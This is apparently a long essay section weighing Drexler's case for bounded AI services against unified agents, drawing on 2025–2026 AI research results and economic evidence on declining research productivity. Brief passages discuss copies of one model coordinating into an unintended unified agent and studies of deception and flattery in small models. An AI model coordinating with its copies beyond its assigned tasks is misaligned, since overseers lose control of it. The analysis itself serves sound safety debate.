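A planning service might recommend giving AI systems more control. *Tools want to become agents*, a short online essay, points out that when a client asks an AI system for the best plan within their resources, the system is one of those resources. The best plan may therefore give the system a large role in carrying it out. The client can ask instead for the best plan that keeps every system's job bounded, but that plan may be worse.

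None of this identifies a technology that services could never produce. Still, a difference in performance can turn into permanent failure if errors build up. Suppose a project needs 1,000 steps in a row, and a service gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If nobody can detect a mistake until the end, the chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. A unified agent that got 99.99 per cent of steps right would succeed about nine times in ten. But if a check after each step catches every error and the service repeats the step until it succeeds, it will finish after about 1,010 tries, one per cent more than a perfect system would need.

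How much services lose by being less capable than a unified agent depends heavily on how well they can check their work. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line. A theory whose predictions nobody can yet test is much harder to check, and research built on it could go wrong for decades. A unified agent would have the same problem, but it would suffer less if its first guesses were better.

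### Would some discoveries need a single great mind?

More time and better checking wouldn't help if some discoveries were beyond any collection of lesser intellects. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group, summarises the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguishes in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is best at tasks that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. *Quality superintelligence*, a wiki entry by Pablo and Leo on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent".

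The reading-group guide gives an example of how working faster differs from adding people. Someone who worked ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching at normal speed would find it only a little sooner than one person, unless they divided the search cleverly.

A collection of services is a collective superintelligence, and probably a fast one, but it is not obvious that speed or numbers would let it make a discovery that depends on seeing many things at once. Suppose a discovery requires someone to notice a connection between four facts, and each fact is known to only one of 100 specialists, chosen at random. The chance that the same specialist knows all four is 100 × (1/100)⁴, or one in a million. With m specialists and k facts, the chance is m^(1−k), so it falls quickly as the number of facts or specialists grows. The specialists could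 share a database, but they would have to know what to look for.

This is a good argument against relying on small, specialised services. It has much less force against services in general, because a single service can know about all 100 fields. It could notice the connection, write it down and stop. A service can have the same quality of thinking as an agent, and it doesn't need open-ended goals to make a discovery like this.

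The usual argument for quality superintelligence is that more advanced minds might be as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees, who couldn't do quantum physics even if a million of them were well organised. This comparison shows that adding more minds doesn't always make up for what each one lacks. It is weaker evidence that there is another such gap above us, because it is only one example. If there is one, the comparison suggests that people couldn't cross it by themselves, but a services-only civilisation would also have AI systems that thought better than people do.

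In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. He draws on the idea of a universal computer, which can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough memory and time. If we lack memory or speed, he argues, we can add them, as we already have with pencil and paper and computers. In his view, claiming that some things would still be beyond our understanding amounts to claiming that the world isn't fully explicable, which he likens to belief in the supernatural.

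Deutsch bases his claim on the proof that universal computers can simulate one another, but nobody has proved that people can understand every explanation. Someone might follow by hand every instruction in a program that had solved a deep problem in physics and still not understand the solution. This may not matter much for building technology, because a design can work even if nobody fully understands it, but it would matter to people deciding whether to use the design.

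Even if Deutsch is right, something people can do "in principle" could take them an enormous amount of time. Drexler mentions a computer that cost about $150,000 in 2017 and could do roughly 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. A person doing one operation every ten seconds on paper would need about 317 million years to repeat one second of its work. Bostrom made a similar point long before *Superintelligence*, in a mailing-list message from his time at the London School of Economics. He accepted that people could in principle do the same things as superintelligences, but thought that superintelligences might have so much more processing power, and find better concepts and methods so quickly, that "qualitatively superior" could be the least misleading description of them.

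The two positions are compatible on this point. If Deutsch's argument works, no explanation is permanently out of reach. Bostrom argues that unaided people might still take far too long to find some explanations. Services are well suited to solving that problem because they supply the speed and memory that people lack. But universality doesn't guarantee success, since being able to understand an explanation once someone has found it doesn't mean being able to find it. Deutsch's argument also doesn't establish how long finding it would take.

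Science already depends on knowledge that no single person holds. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of finite symmetries, takes up tens of thousands of pages by about a hundred authors, too much for any of them to keep in mind. But people who divide up work this way can also wrongly believe for years that it is finished. In 1983 Daniel Gorenstein, who had led much of the effort, announced that the proof was complete, but one part turned out to be unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with more than a thousand further pages.

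The gap in ability between people and chimpanzees may come partly from collective work. In an argument about a different problem, Soares notes that people owe a huge number of their modern abilities to culture and textbooks rather than to their genes. A person who grew up without language or teachers wouldn't discover quantum physics. Culture doesn't explain the whole difference, since a chimpanzee that grows up among books learns no physics. But the best-known example of qualitatively superior intelligence still depended on many ordinary minds passing on their work over centuries.

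A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* argued that the scientific community can't absorb, or even be aware of, most of what its members produce, so adding more scientists does little good. Services that could read everything would ease this problem. The same ability would also let a single large service notice connections that a hundred specialists had missed.

On Bostrom's account, services have another way to reach discoveries they can't make themselves. The reading-group guide explains that the three forms of superintelligence differ in their direct reach, meaning the tasks each does especially well, but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. A collection of services that couldn't find a new theory of gravity might still be able to design an AI system that could. That system could itself be a service, as long as its job ended once it had produced the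 theory or used up its budget.

Not every group of minds can build something more capable than itself. No number of chimpanzees could design a human being, for example. But human researchers have already built AI systems that outperform them at some intellectual tasks, and better services should make them better at building such systems. Services would fall short permanently only if some discovery required a mind that no series of bounded tasks could build or replace. Neither the comparison with apes nor any of the other objections includes an example of such a discovery, though people might find one hard to recognise.

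## What do the AI systems now used in research show?

Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before the AI company OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Both sides of the argument over services therefore had to rely on comparisons with companies, brains and translation software. By late 2026 they could cite AI systems that had proved famous conjectures, sped up the training of their own successors and chosen experiments for robots to run. This evidence bears mainly on the first two premises of the case for services, that services can do the research and that people and coordinating services can combine the results.

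### One model for many jobs

Drexler's report didn't discuss foundation models, and in 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this gave readers the wrong picture. They imagined developers training a new system from scratch for each task in the economy, starting with the cheapest, so that automation would spread slowly. Barnett pointed out that starting from scratch each time becomes extremely wasteful once good performance needs a lot of training.

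He illustrated the point with invented costs. If automating each task separately cost $1 trillion, a thousand tasks would cost $1,000 trillion. If developers could instead spend $999 billion on general ability and $1 billion adapting it to each task, the first task would still cost $1 trillion, but a thousand tasks would cost just under $2 trillion, about 500 times less.

On these numbers, developers would go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything. Barnett also expected only a few firms to supply the underlying models, because training them costs so much. He still saw room for specialized models, since large general models are expensive to run and translation requires less breadth than running a company. He thought the core of Drexler's model might still hold if it were updated.

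Barnett's correction mostly strengthens the case that AI services could reach technological maturity without a unified agent. Filling a gap between services takes much less work if an existing model has already learned most of what the new job requires. But the services then depend on a few models, whose faults carry over to everything built on them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, replied to Barnett that AI was becoming more unified, contrary to what a reader of Drexler would have expected. He said that copies of ChatGPT had the same memories and largely the same values, received the same upgrades and showed no sign of splitting into factions. Barnett answered that GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, didn't coordinate with its copies to achieve long-term goals and was just the kind of bounded service that Drexler had described.

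Kokotajlo's evidence shows how similar the copies are, but similar copies do not necessarily share a plan. Their common training would help them act as a single agent only if they began to share records and plan together.

Drexler conceded part of the criticism in his 2023 update. He had imagined specialised services running on specialised systems, but language models had shown that one technology could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He accepted that this seriously weakened his argument about the complexity of unified agents, and that such agents might be easier to build than he had thought. But he also saw that generality makes specialisation easier, because a broad model is easy to adapt to a narrow role.

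Drexler has since become more confident. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which looks back over two years of his essays, he argues that AI has kept moving in the direction he described. He writes that developers' best results increasingly come from systems with several components, that coordinating those components has become central, and that "agentic" software mostly organises work on particular tasks. He wrote the essay this way too, with Anthropic's model Claude picking out and summarising the main ideas of the series while he steered the revisions and edited the result.

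Drexler is right that the AI systems used in research are made of components, but many of those components are now copies of one model with different instructions. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide by an admirer, lists the trend toward a few very big models among the issues his essays leave open, along with when people would want agents.

### How the discoveries came about

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the research system that best fits the 2019 picture of AI services. It takes a protein's sequence of amino acids, returns a three-dimensional structure and stops. In 2020 it won a competition to predict structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. It learned from roughly 170,000 structures that people had spent decades determining, and people still need experiments to be sure a prediction is right.

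AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses general models in a narrow loop. A person writes a program that scores candidate solutions to a problem. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the best candidates so far, the scoring program tests the changes, and the loop repeats. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires.

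AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the code for training Gemini, which cut total training time by about 1 per cent. This is a small-scale example of the recursive improvement Drexler describes, since halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of that size.

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, works on questions whose answers no program can score. A researcher describes a goal in ordinary language. Copies of Gemini in different roles propose hypotheses, criticise them, rank them through a tournament of paired debates and refine the winners. Drexler had recommended competing proposers and critics, but he wanted critics with different training, and the co-scientist uses one model for every role.

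In one test, a team at Imperial College London asked the system how certain pieces of parasitic DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within two days, its top hypothesis matched the team's unpublished answer, which had taken them about a decade to reach. Many of the clues, however, had already been published. The tournament could establish only which hypothesis the model rated most convincing. The team knew the hypothesis was right because they had already done the experiments.

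In 2026 general models began to settle well-known problems in mathematics. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to the news site The Decoder, nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls the disproof the first time a large language model resolved a somewhat famous problem. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. A month later it released 706 significant results at once.

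A result in computer science followed in October. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had long assumed that no method could do much better than about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and had used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted it with a method that needs about n^1.9992 steps. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. The immediate practical gain is tiny. Even if each step takes no longer than before, the new exponent saves less than 2 per cent of the time for a billion numbers.

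Anthropic reports that in August 2026 Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers, but found a new result on the same subject while trying. According to the published paper, Claude (2026), the model produced and verified the argument itself. Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, and the mathematicians Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it.

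An annotated record from Anthropic follows one copy of Claude through part of this work. Its written brief told it to keep its notes and proofs in files, and it used no search tool. Other copies acted as referees. Apart from the shared model, this closely matches Drexler's proposal of short jobs, written results passed between workers, and separate critics. Claude also recommended that a human number theorist check the findings.

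### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. If the hypothesis is true, a standard estimate of the number of primes below x is wrong by at most roughly √x · log x. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

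Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that he had the idea of combining two quite different techniques that already worked together in a simplified setting, and that he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me" after that.

Alpöge's example of Claude's contribution concerns a method that works for polynomials but not for whole numbers. Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis for systems built from polynomials long ago. One of their arguments depends on how many times a polynomial vanishes at the same point, which they can find by differentiating it. Nobody can differentiate a whole number in that way, so the new proof needed a substitute. Claude suggested a long chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which would imitate one repetition, and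 proposed a chain of length √X for a sum over numbers up to X. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude* that AI could not have found the proof alone, because an exceptionally talented mathematician guided it for months. He takes this as evidence that artificial general intelligence has not arrived. This reliance on human guidance is much less of a problem for the services model, in which people are supposed to set the direction while AI systems do bounded pieces of work.

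The proof is limited as evidence about services, however, because Alpöge chose which ideas to combine, and that choice may be the hardest part of research to commission. Other proofs needed less help. Google DeepMind announced in May 2026 that its AlphaProof Nexus system had proved nine of Erdős's problems autonomously, according to the website of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that computers can check.

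Alpöge released his proof only as Lean code, 17 million lines of it. Someone who read a line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would need about eight years to get through it. Yet other people could confirm within a day that it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. The statement is the right one. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained the hypothesis, and experts had vetted the wording.
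2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the version in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. Every step is valid. Several checking programs, written in different languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

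Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of these programs took less than half an hour. He ran his checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. By contrast, a gap in the classification of finite simple groups stayed open for two decades. With a formal proof, a collection of services could build on a result that nobody had read, without errors accumulating.

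Later research needs more than correctness, though. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know next. "Technical debt" is programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. On this view, a civilisation that requested proofs but never studied them would gradually get worse at choosing what to request.

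The objection is serious, but AI services can also explain proofs. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu used AI heavily in another proof about fluids, which Tao (2026) describes as human-readable in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. He expects digesting the Riemann proof to take some time. If AI systems are much better at finding proofs than at explaining them, the debt Cohn describes will grow.

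The proof also came sooner than forecasters expected. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof around 2050. Forecasters with strong records had put only a 10 per cent chance on AI or anyone else solving another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. A claim that AI services could never do a particular piece of mathematics will therefore probably be proved wrong fairly soon.

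Commentators disagree about how far this success will carry over. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including ways to improve AI. Williams says the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, so AI systems could solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding. The two views are closer than they seem, because much of ordinary life and a good deal of science are hard to test.

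### Research without a quick check

In *The Platform*, Drexler divides the work of creating a technology into design, development, production, deployment and adaptation, and argues that AI can eventually speed up all five. Most of the impressive results so far are in design and development. There is less evidence from laboratories, and it is more mixed.

A-Lab is a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists examined the data and argued that the automated analysis had misidentified many of the products, and that none of them was really new. The robots had mixed and heated the powders successfully, but the system was much less reliable at identifying what it had made.

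A later project aimed at a result that was easier to measure, a lower cost for making a protein outside living cells. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for an automated laboratory to do this. Over six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost fell by 40 per cent. People still prepared and loaded materials. Automation let the laboratory test about 6,000 mixtures at a time, but the system still had to wait for each round to finish before it could learn from the results. This is consistent with the alloy example.

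Good advice alone may do little to help people with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The models were already old by late 2026, and experts might have used them better, so the trial is weak evidence about the long run. It does suggest that models can be much better at answering questions about experiments than at helping people do them.

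Even in software, people remain closely involved. In October 2026, according to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. But the following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the company's measure of progress may be incomplete.

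The length of tasks that AI systems can complete is growing fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025.

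If that rate continued, the horizon would reach 14,000 hours in under three years. That is roughly the seven working years Wiles spent on Fermat's last theorem. Nobody has a set of checkable seven-year tasks to test this on. Completing a task half the time is also good enough only when someone can recognise success. If nobody checked the work until the end, a project that needed ten such tasks in a row would succeed, on average, only once in 1,024 runs.

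Two studies from August 2026 show how much the success of AI systems in research depends on having a score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, describes work at Anthropic in which AI agents tried to reduce ten measurable faults in small models, such as deception and flattery of the user. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

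In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton instead asked models to choose the better of two proposals for safety research. The best model agreed with experts' labels on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, or about 55, against an estimated 77 per cent for people. Guessing would produce agreement on about 46 pairs, give or take five, so the model's score is only weak evidence of any judgement. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, newer models scored near chance or below it.

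This pattern supports the warning in *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) that automating research and development would not be enough for superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. A loop that uses scores to improve AI systems will improve whatever the scores measure, and nobody has yet found a good way to score the choice of a research programme.

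### Which parts of the services model hold up

None of these discoveries needed an AI system with its own multi-year plans. Even the Riemann proof was a bounded job, though a very large one, and the general model behind it didn't have to become a permanent decision-maker. Drexler's claim that great intellectual ability can come without a unified agent looks considerably stronger than it did in 2019. The first premise does too, at least for mathematics and software, but for experimental science it still rests mostly on extrapolation.

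Drexler's picture of specialised systems has held up worst, so the part of his safety case that relied on each system's limited knowledge no longer holds. Developers can still restrict what each copy of a general model may do and what information it may pass on, but large groups of agents with bounded tasks have already coordinated in ways that nobody intended. It therefore remains plausible, as Kokotajlo worries, that copies of one model that share messages and records could come to act as a unified agent without anyone deciding to build one.

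The second premise, about combining the results, is the least tested. People chose the problems in nearly all these cases, and the TASTE results suggest they were right not to leave the choice to AI. But AI's poor judgement about research doesn't favour a unified agent, because anyone building one in 2026 would have had to use the same models. Ngo and Shah expected such an agent to direct long programmes better than services could. Nobody has yet run a programme that long with either, and the projects described here lasted months at most.

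## Are ideas really getting harder to find?

However good AI services become at research, they can't carry a civilisation to technological maturity unless research keeps producing new technology. This is the third premise of the case for services, and economists have found evidence that research now yields much less for the same effort. The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, who start from an accounting identity:

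growth rate of technology = research productivity × research effort

Suppose 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 2 per cent a year. If the same rate of improvement later takes 2,000 researchers, research productivity has halved. Economists can't observe research productivity directly, so they divide growth by research effort. Anything else that slows growth, such as a monopoly that keeps better products off the market, therefore looks like a fall in research productivity.

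### Measuring the fall

In the working paper that preceded the article, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) calculate the number of effective researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of American men with at least four years of college. If such men earn $100,000 a year, a laboratory that spends $10 million counts as 100 effective researchers, whether the money goes on salaries or microscopes. Unlike a headcount, this measure includes equipment and does not treat all researchers as equally able.

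The measure of growth depends on the case. For the US economy it is total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital doesn't explain. For computer chips it is the number of transistors on a chip, and for crops it is the harvest per acre. For medicine it is the number of new drugs, or the years of life people gain as a disease becomes less deadly.

| Case | Period | Research effort multiplied by | Research productivity divided by | Years for productivity to halve |
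|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Since the 1930s | 23 | 41 | 13 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 | 7 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 19 | 9 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6 | 12 | 11 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11 | 4 | 21 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 | 20 |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 | 10 |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 16 | 23 | 7 |

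The crop figures cover research on better seeds, and the figures for the two diseases measure effort by the number of published clinical trials.

Chips are the clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or grown 35 per cent a year. To keep up that pace, the industry needed more than 18 times as many effective researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Other ways of adding up the industry's spending give a factor between 8 and 26.

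For the whole economy, most of the fall in research productivity comes from the rise in effort. Growth slowed by less than half, while the United States came to put 23 times as much effort into research. At this rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same speed.

The results vary with the measure, especially in farming and medicine. If the economists include research on pesticides and other crop protection, research productivity for cotton rises slightly. For cancer as a whole, research productivity fell by a factor of nearly five when measured per clinical trial, but only 1.2 when measured per published paper. It rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each trial to just over one. Ideas in a field may therefore become easier to find for a while before they become harder to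 find.

A steep fall in research productivity doesn't mean that a field is nearly exhausted. In chips, research productivity fell quickly because the technology advanced so quickly. Chip density grew about three-million-fold from 1971 to 2014, while research productivity fell only 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues compare fields by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which the technology improves. The result is about 0.2 for chips (7 per cent divided by 35 per cent) and 3.4 for the US economy. On these figures, a doubling of chip density lowers research productivity by about 13 per cent, while a doubling of total factor productivity lowers it by about 90 per cent.

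### Three possible causes

One explanation is that researchers use up the easy ideas first. Chemists found many of the elements in air, water and rocks, but physicists now have to make new ones in accelerators, a few atoms at a time. AI services wouldn't relieve this problem, because the remaining ideas would be just as hard to find whoever was looking for them. The services could put in far more effort, but so could a unified agent.

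New fields can supply more easy ideas, as electricity and semiconductors once did. Bloom and colleagues looked at the whole economy partly to test whether this makes up for the decline within older fields, and found that it hasn't since the 1930s. Their figures already include the benefit of better tools, since researchers gained computers and the internet during this period. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a short online essay, argues that ideas do get harder to find but people also get better at finding them, and that the second effect has usually been stronger over the long run of history.

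A second explanation is the burden of knowledge. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones reported that inventors were getting their first patents at later ages and working in larger teams. He argued that as knowledge accumulates, people have to study longer to reach the frontier of a field. They cope by specialising more narrowly, and then need colleagues who know what they haven't learned.

Longer study alone can't explain most of the fall. Suppose inventors once started work at 25 and now start at 45, an implausibly large change. If they retire at 65, their working lives have halved, which would account for a factor of 2 out of the 41. Narrower expertise would have to explain much more of the fall, for instance by making people miss connections between fields or spend their time coordinating with one another. Its effect is harder to measure, and Jones didn't link the ages and team sizes to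 economic output in the data.

AI services should reduce this burden more than they reduce any of the other causes. Every human researcher has to learn physics from the beginning, whereas all copies of a model share the same training, which can cover many fields. But much laboratory skill isn't written down, and the people who guide the research and judge its results would still have a lot to learn.

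The third explanation is that institutions allocate research effort badly. Myers and Tham, who study how universities and funders distribute resources for science, note that researchers sometimes fail to get them for reasons that probably have little to do with their productivity. Economists have struggled to estimate how much knowledge is lost as a result. Bloom and colleagues also mention that established companies may do more "defensive" research to protect their market position, and that governments may fund too little basic research.

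Waste can explain a decline in research productivity, though, only if the share of effort wasted has grown. If funders had wasted half their money in every decade since the 1930s, productivity would have been lower throughout but wouldn't have fallen. For waste alone to explain a 41-fold fall, almost 98 per cent of today's effort would have to achieve nothing, even if none was wasted at the start.

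Services could reduce some of this waste by reading every grant application, checking old results and warning researchers when someone has already tried an experiment. They might also make some of it worse, since a company could use them to produce thousands of defensive patents, and many copies of one model might all pursue the same fashionable idea. People would still decide what to fund. AI models score poorly at choosing between research proposals, which suggests they can't yet take over that decision.

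### Is steady percentage growth the right benchmark?

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises technology by a given percentage. They acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" When the working paper came out, the economist Brad DeLong (2017) agreed in *Should-Read* that progress was getting harder by this measure, but asked why anyone should expect a fixed number of researchers to keep producing the same percentage gain.

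Whether we count transistors or percentage growth makes an enormous difference for chips. By 2014 the industry was adding about three million times as many transistors to a chip each year as in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. Measured in transistors, each researcher's contribution had grown more than 160,000-fold.

DeLong's doubt undermines Bloom and colleagues' most famous example, but it affects most of their evidence less. Corn yields roughly doubled, so a 52-fold fall in percentage terms is still about a 26-fold fall if we count bushels. Total factor productivity has roughly tripled since the 1930s, which leaves a fall of about 14-fold for the US economy. The medical cases don't depend on percentages, because Bloom and colleagues counted new drugs and years of life.

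The right benchmark for technological maturity depends on how far away the target is. Steady gains of the present size might be enough if a starship needed an engine 20 per cent better than today's. But if it needed one a million times more powerful, such gains would take far too long, and it would matter a great deal whether research could keep up its percentage growth.

### The dispute over disruptive science

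Another line of evidence uses citations instead of economic growth. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They used the CD index, which measures whether later work builds on a paper alone or also on the earlier research that it cited:

CD = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its references. If a is 6, b is 2 and c is 2, the score is 0.4. A score of 1 means that all of these later papers cite the paper but none of its references, and −1 means that they all cite both. Park and colleagues found that average scores had fallen steeply since the mid-twentieth century.

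The index seems to measure something real. Clancy (2022), in *December 2022 Updates*, reports that papers that won Nobel prizes tend to score high and that review articles score lower than the papers they review. The index also closely matched the judgement of 20 scholars asked to name disruptive and undisruptive papers.

But a paper with no references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, since b and c are both zero. In August 2026 *Nature* published a critique by Vincent Holst and colleagues, who had checked random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents recorded as having no references. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references, which the database had missed. Such errors were more common for older work, so they made the past look more disruptive than it was. VUB, the Brussels university where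 Holst works, quotes a co-author as saying that "almost the entire decline" disappears after correction. The critique's title claims only that such errors "can partially drive" the decline.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that the decline remains when they use the critics' data and leave out every paper without references. The average paper's disruptiveness still fell by about 16 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also estimate that a fifth of the critics' sample wasn't research. The sample included obituaries, *Curious George* picture books and 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the 100 papers the critics had checked by hand, 48 were also in the database that the 2023 study used for papers, and that database had the correct references for 45 of them. Holst answers that the criticism also holds for a reconstruction of the original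 data, but Funk says the critics did the reconstruction improperly.

The index has another problem even when papers without references are left out. Scientists publish more papers than they used to, so more later papers can cite any given reference, and c tends to grow. In the example above, raising c from 2 to 12 halves the score to 0.2, even though later papers cite the paper itself just as before. The Economist describes a study that tried to correct for this and found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Park and colleagues say that their result holds after such corrections, and that studies using the text of papers and patents instead of citations also find a decline.

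The patent evidence also has problems. *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents* (2023) points out that the original analysis did not account for a change in US law that allowed patents to cite applications as well as granted patents. With this and other corrections, the number of highly disruptive patents has increased since 1980.

The average paper can become less disruptive even as the number of breakthroughs rises. This would happen if scientists made twice as many breakthroughs but published ten times as many papers. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, describes the finding similarly, saying that breakthroughs still happen but make up a shrinking share of the literature. For a civilisation trying to reach technological maturity, the number of breakthroughs matters more than the share. Even if Park and colleagues are right, their result would be evidence that each paper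 yields less on average, which is much less worrying than a shortage of discoveries.

### Who does the research, and what happens to the ideas

Research could also yield less because researchers are less able, on average, than they used to be. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017. The share of the workforce in research roughly tripled over that period, mainly because many more people went to college. If the most able people were already in research, the newcomers would have lowered the average.

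Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from earnings. Researchers who moved to other graduate jobs earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the borderline between research and other work were less able than the average researcher. The estimate depends on a model of career choice, but other evidence supports it. In an appendix, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) report that test scores fell from one generation to the next among scientists and engineers, but not among other workers. Inventors who started in the 2010s also received over 40 per cent fewer citations for their early patents than those who started in the 1980s. Ekerdt and Wu caution that the burden of knowledge could explain part of this, since newer inventors may take longer to become productive.

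Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the US economy fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. A halving of researchers' ability over roughly the same period would explain a substantial part of that decline but leave a fourfold fall unexplained. Bloom and colleagues tried to allow for talent by measuring effort in wages, since less able researchers earn less. But they acknowledged that this could go wrong if college graduates in general became less able, which is the change Ekerdt and Wu emphasise.

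Ekerdt and Wu call this kind of decline transitional because it ends once the share of people in research stops rising. It would hardly affect AI services, because the millionth copy of a model is as capable as the first.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) challenge the assumption that slow growth means a shortage of ideas. They examine two steps separately, from research spending to patents and from patents to growth. Their data cover US private-sector firms with employees, whether publicly traded or privately held, from 1977 to 2021.

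The first step seems to be as strong as ever. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose. A firm that increased its research spending by 10 per cent could expect about 2.5 per cent more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.7 per cent more by the mid-2010s. To check that firms weren't just patenting more trivial ideas, Fort and colleagues looked at breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an Asterisk magazine article on this research, says that firms now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977.

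The second step hasn't weakened either. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also tended to have faster growth in sales per worker, and the link was stronger at the end of the period than at the beginning. The growth that firms had for other reasons did decline after the early 1990s. Some of that growth could have come from other firms' ideas, so Fort and colleagues can't rule out that ideas now spread less easily.

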